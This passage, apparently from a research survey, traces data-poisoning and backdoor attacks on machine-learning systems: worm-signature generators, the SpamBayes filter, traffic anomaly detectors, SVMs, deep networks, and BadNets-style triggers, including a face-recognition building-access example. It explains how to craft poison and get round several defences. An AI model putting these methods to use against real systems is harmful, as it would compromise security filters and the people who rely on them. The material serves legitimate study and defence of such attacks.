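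Polygraph handles stray flows by grouping similar ones, always merging the pair whose shared tokens cause the fewest false alarms on innocuous traffic. Perdisci and colleagues put some of each worm copy's random strings into its decoy but left out the strings needed for the break-in. The random strings are rarer in ordinary traffic than the essential ones, so Polygraph tends to pair each copy with its decoy and generate a signature that is useless against other copies.

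To defeat the Bayes signature, the decoys also carried overlapping fragments of strings found in 5 to 20% of ordinary traffic, such as "Firefox/0.10.1". An ordinary request containing the whole string receives the scores of all its fragments and can score higher than the worm. In one test, a threshold low enough to catch every worm copy also blocked 11.74% of harmless flows, and setting it any higher let every copy through.

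Polygraph's designers had reported that it tolerated at least 80% noise. Perdisci and colleagues tested their own reimplementation, because the original was not publicly available. With one decoy per copy, which made half the pool noise, they defeated the Bayes signature in 90 to 100% of runs, the conjunction signature in 65 to 73% and the token-subsequence signature in 40 to 60%, depending on the strings in the decoys. They defeated all three at once in only 20 to 44% of runs. With two decoys per copy, which made two-thirds of the pool noise, this rose to 62 to 85%. They concluded that 50% noise could stop Polygraph from producing useful signatures most of the time. But a defender needs only one working signature, and at 50% noise at least one still worked in most runs.

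Newsome, Karp and Song, who designed Polygraph, published the other attack in *Paragraph* (2006). They pointed out that a defender can keep decoys out of the pool by monitoring a server to see which flows break into it. They then showed that a worm can mislead the learner even if every label is correct, which makes theirs a clean-label attack. The attacker writes all the worm samples but needs no access to the innocuous pool. Mahloujifar and two colleagues (2018) note that Kearns and Li's impossibility proof relies on wrong labels, so it doesn't cover this case.

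In the "dropped red herring" attack, every copy of the worm at first carries 400 unnecessary strings, so the learned conjunction signature requires all of them. The worm then leaves out one string, and every new copy passes the filter until the learner receives a sample without that string and updates the signature. After each update, the worm drops another string, so the signature remains useless until the learner has seen 400 samples.

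Newsome and colleagues modelled the effect for a million vulnerable computers and a learner monitoring 1,000 of the internet's roughly 4.3 billion addresses. Between one sample and the next, an unblocked worm infects about one in 1,000 of the remaining vulnerable machines. If five samples yield a correct signature, the worm infects 4,990 machines, or 0.5% (the paper misprints this as .0499%). If it takes 400, the worm infects 330,000, or 33%. Even these figures are optimistic for the defender, because the model assumes that each new signature reaches every machine instantly.

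The Bayes signature withstood red herrings, so Newsome and colleagues designed a "correlated outlier" attack for it. Each copy of the worm includes a few tokens from a set that occurs together in some ordinary traffic. Suppose the set has ten tokens, each present in 5% of innocuous flows, and every worm copy carries three at random. Each token then appears in 30% of worm samples, so it multiplies a flow's score by 0.30/0.05 = 6 (or, equivalently, adds log 6, as Perdisci and colleagues describe it). An ordinary flow with all ten tokens scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the worm's essential strings appear in one innocuous flow in 100,000, a worm copy scores 6³ × 100,000, or about 22 million. Any threshold low enough to catch the worm also blocks those ordinary flows, and collecting more samples doesn't help.

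Another signature generator, Hamsa, offered a partial defence against red herrings because it stops adding tokens once a signature causes few enough false alarms. Newsome and colleagues considered a variant attack in which each copy of the worm carries a random selection of the 400 strings. After 100 samples, Hamsa missed 5% of worms while Polygraph missed 70%. They favoured the more thorough remedy of analysing how each part of a flow affects the program under attack and ignoring strings that have no effect.

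Chung and Mok had the opposite aim when they attacked a third generator, Autograph, in 2006. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the attacker's machine first behaves suspiciously and then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests. Autograph generates rules that block this traffic, and those rules also block legitimate users.

### The SpamBayes filter, 2008

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that its owner regularly retrains it on incoming mail and that the attacker can send some of that mail. The attacker writes the body of each message but not the header, and every attack email is correctly labeled as spam.

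SpamBayes learns a score for each word *w* from four counts: the numbers of spam and legitimate emails, *N*ₛ and *N*ₕ, and the numbers of each that contain the word, *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₕ(*w*). The raw score is

*P*(*w*) = *N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) / (*N*ₕ*N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ*N*ₕ(*w*))

SpamBayes adjusts a word's score towards a preset value when the word is rare. It then combines the scores of up to 150 of the most informative words into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it classifies a message as legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

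The dictionary attack fills each email with tens of thousands of words. A word that appears in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and one of 5,000 spam emails has a raw spam score of 1/21, or about 0.05. If 101 attack emails containing the word are added to the spam, it appears in 102 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to about 0.83. A legitimate email containing many such words now looks like spam, even though the attacker has never seen the victim's mail.

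The tests used a training set of 10,000 real emails from a public collection, half of them spam. When 1% of the training emails (101 messages) were attack emails built from 90,000 words taken from Usenet discussion groups, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. Attack emails built from an ordinary English dictionary did less damage because they lacked slang and common misspellings.

The attacker contributes far more of the text than the 1% figure suggests. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that with 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original emails together. Even so, the damage was much greater than the minimum that theory says is unavoidable. When 1% of the examples are malicious, Kearns and Li's limit only rules out guaranteeing an error rate of about 1% or lower. Much of the harm probably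 came from the way SpamBayes counts words, since a single message with 90,000 words raises the count for every one of them.

The focused attack is the targeted availability attack mentioned earlier. For example, a company bidding for a contract might want the victim to miss a rival's bid. It sends the victim spam containing words likely to appear in that bid, such as the rival's name and products, so that the filter blocks the real message. The company doesn't alter the rival's email, so this is targeted poisoning.

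Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target emails, with 300 attack emails added to an inbox of 5,000. (They give this as 16% of the inbox, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. One, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without a given email, tests both versions on 50 other messages, and discards the email if it makes the results clearly worse. They repeated the comparison five times for each email, using random training sets of 20 messages. Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all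 the dictionary emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages in the test. RONI failed against the focused attack because that attack harms only a future email, which is not among the 50 test messages.

The other defence resets the two classification thresholds after each round of training, on the theory that a dictionary attack raises all scores but leaves their order mostly intact. It stopped SpamBayes from classifying legitimate mail as spam, but the filter labelled almost all real spam "unsure" even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Nelson and colleagues call both defences successful, but this one left the filter of little use for identifying spam.

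In April 2008, Mason (2008) drew attention to the paper's attacks in a post to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, and suggested that RONI might be worth implementing. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

### A traffic detector based on principal components, 2009

Spam filters and signature generators learn from examples of harmful and harmless data. An anomaly detector learns only from normal data and flags whatever differs too much from it. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper on a different kind of classifier, describes earlier poisoning research as limited to simple anomaly detectors. That description leaves out the attacks on Polygraph and SpamBayes.

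In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) poisoned a detector that looks for unusual volumes of traffic in a large network. The detector uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and treats variation in those directions as normal. It raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them. Someone planning to flood part of the network can first send irregular bursts of extra traffic there, so that the detector learns to treat large swings as normal.

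In an invented example, a network has two independent links, and the detector treats only the main direction of traffic variation as normal. Traffic on link A has a variance of 100 and traffic on link B a variance of 1, so the main direction is along A, and a surge of 50 units on B triggers an alarm. The attacker then adds 50 units to B in one of every twenty time slots, which raises B's variance by 0.05 × 0.95 × 50², or about 119. B now varies more than A, so the main direction turns towards B, and a later surge on B raises no alarm.

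Variance is vulnerable because it squares each deviation, so a few large bursts dominate it. Rubinstein and colleagues' defence estimates the components with a robust procedure, meaning that a small share of extreme values has little effect on the result. In the example, the median distance from the median hardly changes on B when 5% of the time slots contain a burst, so a procedure based on it would still choose A. In their tests on network traffic, the robust detector withstood the poisoning and kept a significantly lower false-positive rate under attack than the original detector.

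### Dragging a centroid, 2010

Kloft and Laskov analysed an even simpler detector, which computes the mean, or centroid, of *n* training points and flags any input farther than a radius *r* from it. Since normal traffic changes over time, the detector keeps learning by adding each accepted input to its training data and updating the mean. The attacker knows the algorithm and the training data, and can send new inputs but not alter stored ones.

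The attacker wants the detector to accept an input that lies well outside the radius. The best strategy is to send points exactly on the boundary, in the direction of that input. The detector accepts each point and moves its centre slightly towards it, which also moves the boundary closer to the attacker's input.

Suppose there are 100 clean points, the radius is 1, and the attacker wants to drag the centre 3 radii, far enough for the detector to accept an input that was originally 4 radii away. If the detector keeps all its data, the first attack point is one of 101 and moves the centre by 1/101, the next moves it by 1/102, and so on. After *i* attack points the centre has moved

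1/101 + 1/102 + … + 1/(100 + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/100)

Kloft and Laskov rearrange this bound to get the minimum number of points, *n*(exp(*D*) − 1) for a distance of *D* radii. In this example, that is 100 × (exp(3) − 1), or 1,909 after rounding up. Adding the fractions directly gives 1,919, because the logarithm slightly overstates the attacker's progress. Moving the centre 6 radii would take more than 40,000 points. Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006, and the growth seemed reassuring.

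This reassuring result holds only if the detector never discards a point, which makes it slow to follow genuine changes in traffic. If each new point instead replaces one at the current mean, the number of points stays at 100 and every attack point moves the centre by 1/100 of a radius. The attacker then needs 300 points to move it 3 radii and 600 to move it 6. Kloft and Laskov reach equally pessimistic conclusions for detectors that discard the oldest point or a random one. In their simulations, the centre also moved in proportion to the number of attack points when the detector discarded the point nearest to the new one, even though this rule preserves variety in the data. With high-dimensional data, the centre moved even faster under this rule than when the discarded point was at the mean.

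These counts assume that the attacker sends all the traffic during the attack. Kloft and Laskov also consider an attacker who sends only a share ν of it. Each attack point then pushes the centre forward by 1/*n* of a radius, while each clean point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average, where *D* is the distance already moved. The average movement stops when the two balance:

ν = (1 − ν)*D*, or *D* = ν/(1 − ν)

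An attacker who sends 10% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by about 0.11 radii on average, however long the attack lasts. Moving it 3 radii requires 75% of the traffic. Kearns and Li's limit rearranges to the same expression, *e* = β/(1 − β). In both cases, the bound is the ratio of malicious to clean examples.

This calculation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all clean points. In practice, some of them fall outside the boundary once the centre has moved, which weakens the pull on the centre back towards its starting position but also causes more false alarms. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose a second safeguard of stopping learning when the false-positive rate exceeds a set level. In experiments with real web traffic and exploits, they found that their theoretical bounds were tight and the safeguards were practical.

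## Poisoning as an optimisation problem, 2011 to 2017

The early attacks each exploited a weakness in one design. The dictionary emails sent to SpamBayes and the boundary points sent to a centroid detector would be little use against a different learner. Two researchers behind those attacks, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov, then joined Battista Biggio to attack the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Their 2011 paper dealt with training labels corrupted by an attacker. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), they chose poisoned points by a calculation that others could adapt to different learners.

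### An optimisation inside an optimisation

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible faces a bilevel problem, meaning an optimisation problem with another one inside it. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, give a general form that covers the 2012 attack and several later ones. In simplified notation it is

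max over *P* of *V*(*ŵ*), subject to *ŵ* ∈ arg min over *w* of *F*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*)

*T* is the clean training data, *P* the poisoned points and *F* the loss that the victim minimises in training. The inner problem is ordinary training, which produces the weights *ŵ* that best fit the clean and poisoned points together. *V* is the loss of the resulting model on separate, clean validation data. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the points *P* that make *V* as large as possible, knowing that the victim will train on them.

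The attacker starts with some poisoned point *x*, works out which small change to it would raise *V* fastest, makes that change, and repeats. This is called gradient ascent. Trial and error can't solve the problem because every candidate needs its own training run, and even if each pixel were only black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible 28-by-28 images, a number with 237 digits.

The difficulty is that *x* affects *V* through training. When training has finished, the gradient of *F* with respect to the weights is zero. If *x* moves slightly and the victim retrains, the gradient must be zero again at the new weights. Let *H* be the matrix of second derivatives of *F* with respect to the weights (the Hessian), and let *M* describe how the gradient of *F* changes when *x* moves. The two effects have to cancel, so

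*M* + *H*(d*ŵ*/d*x*) = 0, or d*ŵ*/d*x* = −*H*⁻¹*M*

Multiplying this by *g*, the gradient of *V* with respect to the weights, gives the direction in which the attacker should move the point:

d*V*/d*x* = −*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*M*

(A further term appears if *x* enters the classifier's formula directly.)

An invented model with a single weight shows the formula at work. The model predicts *wx* for an input *x*. Its clean training data consist of an input of 1 with the answer 1 and an input of 2 with the answer 2, so least-squares training gives *w* = 1. The attacker adds one point with the false answer −1 and chooses its input *x*. Training on all three points then gives

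*w* = (5 − *x*)/(5 + *x*²)

At *x* = 1, the weight is 4/6, or about 0.67. *H* is 5 + *x*² = 6 and *M* is 2*wx* + 1 = 2.33, so d*w*/d*x* is −2.33/6, or −0.39. Moving the point from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower *w* by about 0.039, and retraining confirms this. Since *w* is already too low, lowering it further increases the validation error, so the attacker keeps moving the point to the right. The ascent ends near *x* = 10.5, where *w* is about −0.05 and the model no longer captures the relationship.

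An attacker who starts at −0.8 does much worse, because the ascent stops near −0.48, where *w* is 1.05 and the model is nearly as good as before. Gradient ascent finds a nearby peak, which may not be the highest one. Mei and Zhu (2015) note in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that always finds the best answer.

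### How one point moves a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides, and pays a penalty for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, its score for an input *x* is

*f*(*x*) = Σ *α*ⱼ*y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ⱼ, *x*) + *b*

where *K* is a measure of similarity called a kernel. Training sets the constant *b* and gives each training point an influence *α* between 0 and a limit *C*. Points well clear of the margin get an *α* of 0 and don't affect the boundary. Points that violate the margin get the maximum, *C*. Those exactly on the margin get values in between, and their scores satisfy *yf*(*x*) = 1.

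Biggio and colleagues used these conditions to predict how the SVM responds when a poisoned point moves. A small move changes the point's similarity to each margin point, which would push the margin points' scores away from their required values. The *α* values of the margin points and the constant *b* must therefore change to compensate:

*Q*Δ*α* + *y*Δ*b* + *α*ₚΔ*q* = 0 and *y*ᵀΔ*α* = 0

*Q* holds the similarities between margin points, with a sign that depends on whether their labels agree. *q* holds the same quantities between the margin points and the poisoned point, *y* the margin points' labels, and *α*ₚ the influence of the poisoned point, which the calculation treats as fixed. The second equation keeps the two classes' total influence equal, as SVM training requires. Solving the pair gives

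Δ*α* = −(*α*ₚ/ζ)(ζ*Q*⁻¹ − *vv*ᵀ)Δ*q* and Δ*b* = −(*α*ₚ/ζ)*v*ᵀΔ*q*

with *v* = *Q*⁻¹*y* and ζ = *y*ᵀ*Q*⁻¹*y*. From these changes the attacker can calculate the new score of every validation example. The attack measures the damage by the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yf*(*x*)), which is zero for examples safely on the correct side and grows steadily for the others. (The final gradient formula in the paper lacks a minus sign. An attacker who followed it literally would reduce the loss.)

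The attacker starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the other class's label. The attacker then retrains the SVM with this point included, computes the gradient, moves the point a short fixed distance and repeats until the validation loss stops rising. The steps have to be small because the equations hold only while the same points stay on the margin. A badly chosen starting point can also drift clear of the margin, where it no longer influences the SVM and the attack stalls.

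The method also works with curved boundaries, because the attacker needs only the derivatives of the kernel. Earlier attacks on such classifiers produced points in an abstract feature space, which an attacker has no practical way to turn back into inputs. This method changes the input itself, such as the pixels of an image.

### The digit experiments

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, using three pairs: 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. They trained each linear SVM on 100 images of 784 pixels. The attacker had 500 validation images, and the final test used about 2,000 images of each digit.

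In the published runs, a single poisoned image, about 1% of the training set, raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each attack began with an ordinary image given the wrong label, which did much less damage on its own. During the gradient ascent, the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it looked more like a 1, and the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" became rounder.

They also added more poisoned points one at a time and averaged the results over many random training sets. The error grew steadily with the share of poisoned points but varied a lot between runs, which they attribute to the small samples. The small training sets probably also made the attack easier, since 100 images only loosely constrain a classifier with 784 weights.

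The attacker in these tests knows the learning algorithm and all the training data. Biggio and colleagues call full knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but defend the assumption as a way to measure the worst case and say a real attacker could collect similar data instead. They see the need to control labels as an important practical limitation, because a spammer can't normally make users mark a message as legitimate. Some services do give attackers this control. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, let users confirm or reject its verdicts, and Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that false feedback could gradually poison it.

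Another obstacle is turning the computed numbers back into a real object. This is trivial for an image, but a list of word statistics may not match any email that a person could write.

### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can change only labels can't use gradient ascent directly, because a label can't change by a small amount. Trying every combination is also impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 labels out of 100 and each requires a new training run.

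Xiao, Xiao and Eckert addressed this problem for SVMs in 2012. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), they formulated an optimisation problem whose solution is the set of label flips that maximises classification error. In *Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (2017), Yang, Wu and colleagues describe the method as linear programming applied to a simpler approximation of the problem. They consider it effective but think it may be too closely tied to its target model to apply widely. Random label flipping became the usual baseline for later attacks.

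### Changing a linear model's conclusions

Mei and Zhu generalised the attacker's aim beyond raising the error rate. Their attacker minimises the sum of a risk, which measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how much of the data the attacker had to change. They derived this formulation from machine teaching, the study of how to design the best lesson for a learner, by treating the attacker as the teacher. Their solution replaces the inner problem, training the model, with its optimality conditions. It requires data that the attacker can change continuously and a learner with a convex loss, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum.

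In one experiment, an SVM predicted the quality of 1,600 wines from 11 measurements, and the attacker wanted alcohol to appear to be the only measurement that mattered. The attacker could change the measurements but not the labels. The optimised attack achieved this with an effort score of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler method. In another experiment, a logistic regression model, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, filtered 4,601 emails. The attacker made the model give no weight to the word "credit" with an effort score of 232, compared with 390 for a baseline that set the word's frequency to zero in every email.

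Their example from climate data shows how the definition of effort affects the attack. A straight line fitted to the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000 has a slope of about −0.1, a sign of warming. The attacker wants to remove the downward trend. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, their formula spreads the change over the whole century and, for a slope of exactly −0.1, alters no year by more than 5 days. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record, by about 172 days. The second attack changes fewer days in total, but it would be obvious on a graph.

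Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, returned to indiscriminate poisoning, this time against three linear methods. LASSO penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives many of them to exactly zero and so selects a few features. Ridge regression penalises their squares and tends to keep all the features, and the elastic net combines the two penalties. After training on 300 PDF files, the models used counts of 114 keywords to classify files as malicious or harmless.

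Adding 75 poisoned files, 20% of the enlarged training set, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. The other two methods did slightly better. Less than 5% poison was enough to change LASSO's choice of features so much that it overlapped with the original choice hardly more than a random selection would. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression held up best because it spreads its weights more evenly, which limits the effect of each training point.

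They also tested whether the attacker needs to know the training data. An attacker who designed the poison using a different sample of 300 files did about as much damage as one with the victim's own files. At least for these models, keeping the training data secret offered little protection.

### Why deep networks were too expensive

The formula for the gradient contains *H*⁻¹, and *H* has a row and a column for every weight. Muñoz-González and colleagues estimated that, for a model with *p* weights, the calculation needs memory on the order of *p*² and computing time on the order of *p*³.

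A linear digit classifier has 784 weights, one per pixel. Its matrix has 784², or about 615,000, entries and takes up about 2.5 MB at 4 bytes per entry. A deep image network may have 25 million weights, so its matrix would have 625 trillion entries and take up about 2.5 petabytes, a billion times as much. Inverting it would take roughly 1.6 × 10²² operations, ignoring constant factors. This would take about 50 years at ten trillion operations a second, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every step.

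The SVM attack had avoided this problem because its equations have only one unknown for each margin point and one more for *b*, so 100 training images give at most 101 unknowns. This shortcut isn't available for deep networks.

Another problem is that the derivation assumes training has reached a point where the gradient is exactly zero, but developers usually stop training a deep network before then. The calculation also predicts only small movements within one valley of the loss. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and a slightly different dataset may lead training into another one.

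### Influence functions and a frozen network

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided constructing the matrix. The attacker needs only the product of *H*⁻¹ and a particular vector, which can be approximated through a series of steps that multiply *H* by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient, because it can be done by computing the gradient at the current weights, moving the weights slightly along the vector, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the distance moved.

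An influence function, an older tool from statistics, uses this product to estimate how a prediction would change if a training example were given slightly more or less weight. Koh and Liang extended it to small changes in the example itself and used the result for targeted poisoning. They note that their attack is mathematically equivalent to the gradient attack of 2012.

They attacked Inception v3, a deep image network, used to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 1,800 images, and the network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They tried to make the network misclassify each of those 591 by altering training images but not their labels. Altering one training image was enough for 335 of the test images, or 57%. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one. They attacked each test image separately, with its own version of the training set.

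In all these runs, however, they trained only the network's top layer and kept the others frozen. As they acknowledge, this amounts to logistic regression on features the network has already learned, so the inner problem was convex and much smaller than training the whole network. They also checked the influence estimates on a network whose training had not converged. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86, but that network had only 2,616 weights.

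The alterations were too small for a person to see, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file, which rounds pixels to 256 levels of brightness, would erase them. The attacker therefore had to supply training images at higher precision. The labels stayed correct, as they did in later clean-label attacks, which returned to the bilevel problem for networks trained in full.

### Running the training backwards

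Muñoz-González and colleagues dropped the requirement that training reach an exact minimum. They treat it as a fixed number of steps, *N*, each of which shifts the weights a little:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇*F*(*w*ₜ)

where η is the step size. The final weights are then the result of a long but ordinary chain of calculations, and backpropagation through that chain shows how they depend on the poisoned point. Normally this requires storing the weights after every step, which takes too much memory for a large network. Back-gradient optimisation instead reconstructs the earlier weights by reversing the steps one at a time, and accumulates the gradient along the way. The cost grows in proportion to *N*. In their experiments on small models, 60 to 200 steps were enough.

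With 100 emails in the clean training set and poison making up 15% of the data, the attack raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%. The error of a neural network with one hidden layer of 10 units reached 25%. In a test with all ten digits and 1,000 clean training images, 60 poisoned images almost doubled the error of a logistic regression model. In a version designed to make the model classify 8s as 3s, 40 poisoned images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

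They then poisoned a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights, adjusting all its layers. (The Hessian of even this modest network would take up about 810 GB.) The network was trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker added 10 poisoned images. The error rose slightly, but not significantly. Under the same conditions, the attack raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it to 2.1%. Poison designed for the logistic regression model had no effect on the convolutional network.

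This result suggests that deep networks resist indiscriminate poisoning better than linear models do, but it comes from one experiment with less than 1% poison. The difference may be because a deep network can memorise the false examples, whereas a linear model has to tilt its whole boundary to fit them. Koh and Liang also had an easier goal, since they needed only one image to be misclassified, while an indiscriminate attack has to cause errors on many. An attacker who plants a trigger, as in the backdoors of the same year, doesn't need to solve a bilevel problem.

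### Letting another network make the poison

Yang and colleagues avoided the second derivatives. Their baseline, the "direct gradient method", changes one pixel at a time and measures the effect on the target model's loss. Each step takes 784 measurements for a digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph. Their faster method trains a second network, called a generator, to produce the poisoned image. The generator adjusts each new image according to how much the previous one changed the target model's loss.

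They attacked two networks with one poisoned image at a time. The generator reduced the accuracy of a small digit-recognition network with one hidden layer from 96.82% to 16.59%. It reduced the accuracy of a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 71.20% to 20.74%. The direct method reduced the digit network's accuracy further, to 8.84%, and did about the same damage as the generator to the convolutional network. But it took almost an hour to produce one image for the convolutional network, while the generator took 14 seconds, which was 239 times faster.

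These much stronger figures are not directly comparable with the negligible effect that Muñoz-González and colleagues found. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact weights of a trained network, and they apply the poisoned image as an update to it, so its effect isn't diluted by a thousand clean images in a full training run. Their digit network was so sensitive to such updates that even an unoptimised mislabelled digit reduced its accuracy to about 70%. They expect regular retraining on a larger scale to weaken the attack. The poison was also easy to detect in their digit tests, because every poisoned image produced a clearly larger loss than any normal one.

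Muñoz-González and colleagues claim to be the first to poison a deep network in all its layers without using a substitute model. Yang and colleagues, whom they don't cite, had published their attack in March 2017, so the claim depends on whether updating a finished network counts as poisoning its training. The back-gradient method did not solve the problem of heavy computation. In 2019, in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues still described bilevel attacks as computationally demanding and of limited use against deep networks, and used a generator instead.

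## Backdoors in deep image classifiers, 2017

While some researchers were still trying to make bilevel poisoning computationally feasible for deep networks, four groups published attacks in 2017 that avoided the problem. Each group trained a network to respond to a trigger while keeping its accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged. The attacker is a malicious trainer in Gu and colleagues' paper and in *Neural Trojans*, someone who alters a finished network in Liu and colleagues' paper, and someone who can only add training data in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017).

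### Digits with a bright pixel

Gu and colleagues used a threat model in which the user fixes the network's architecture and a malicious trainer must return weights for it. They began with the MNIST digits and a standard convolutional network that reads 99.5% of test digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

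BadNets (2017) kept the original images in the training set and added copies with the trigger and a false label. In some runs, the training error settled only after changes to training settings such as the step size. Someone who only contributes data can't make those changes.

One series of tests used a single-pixel trigger to make the network classify one chosen digit as another, covering all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. In every case, the network gave the attacker's chosen label for at least 99.91% of the test images with the trigger, and its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

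A harder version, the "all-to-all" attack, makes the network read each triggered digit as the next one up, so a 3 becomes a 4. The network must still recognise the digit, because the trigger alone doesn't determine the answer. The backdoored network gave the attacker's intended answer for 99.44% of triggered images. Its error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network without the backdoor.

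The experiment showed that a single network of the original size can classify clean digits, detect the trigger and give the shifted answers. Gu and colleagues also found first-layer filters (small sets of weights that the network applies across the whole image) that seemed to respond only to the trigger.

BadNets used a lot of poisoned data, which made up 10%, 33% or 50% of the training set. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but slightly increased the error on clean images. An attacker who controls the whole training process has little reason to use less, because the user never sees the poisoned data.

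### Stickers on street signs

Gu and colleagues then attacked a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Its dataset had 8,612 images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The researchers digitally pasted the trigger onto stop signs in the training images and changed the labels to "speed limit".

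The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe the loss as less than 1%, which is true for the square and the flower but not for the bomb. The network with the bomb backdoor also recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the network without a backdoor, a drop that a user might have noticed by checking each class separately.

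They also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a backdoor trained on digitally edited images can respond to a physical object, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how often it would work at other distances or in other light.

In another test, the attacker gave each sign with the yellow square a random wrong label. Accuracy on these signs fell to 1.3%. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, so the square alone caused some errors, but far fewer.

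### What survived retraining for a new task

Developers often download a trained network and adapt it to a new task, which is called transfer learning. To test whether a backdoor survives this process, Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network on clean images of Swedish signs in five classes. They kept the convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and trained the final three layers from scratch.

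The resulting network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network derived from a US model without the backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points with the backdoor and 2.5 without it. The backdoor still caused errors, but the attacker could no longer choose which wrong answer the network gave, because it had different classes from the US model.

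The backdoor survived because retraining left the convolutional layers in place. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last of these layers that were active only when the trigger was present, and these neurons still responded to the trigger on Swedish signs. This activity never occurred while the new final layers were being trained, which is probably why it led to errors.

An attacker can strengthen the effect before publishing the network by multiplying the weights leading into these neurons by a factor *k*. With *k* = 20, accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. Gu and colleagues' main result, a 25% drop, comes from this strengthened version and matches the difference between 45.1% and the honest network's 70.2% on triggered signs. They report a 3% loss in clean accuracy, but their figures show a loss of 4.4 points relative to the honest network. With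 *k* = 100, triggered accuracy fell to 30.8% and clean accuracy to 59.4%, low enough that a careful user would probably reject the network.

### An attacker who only adds data

Chen and colleagues gave the attacker much less power. Their attacker is an insider, or an intruder, who adds a few labelled images to a company's training set without knowing the network's architecture or any of the other training data. In their main example, a face-recognition system controls access to a building, and the attacker wants to be identified as an employee who can enter most rooms.

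The tests used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The main model attacked was DeepID, a nine-layer convolutional network that correctly identified 97.83% of clean test images. An attack counted as successful only if the network identified the input as the target person with a probability above 0.85.

The simplest attack uses one photograph as the trigger. The attacker adds five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labelled with the target's name. In each of ten runs, the network then identified the photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target. But the noise changed each pixel by at most 5 of 255 brightness levels, so the test images were nearly identical to the training images. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the network would classify a new photograph of the same person.

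A more useful backdoor has a trigger that the attacker can add to any face. Blending mixes an image *x* with a pattern *k*:

*x*′ = α*k* + (1 − α)*x*

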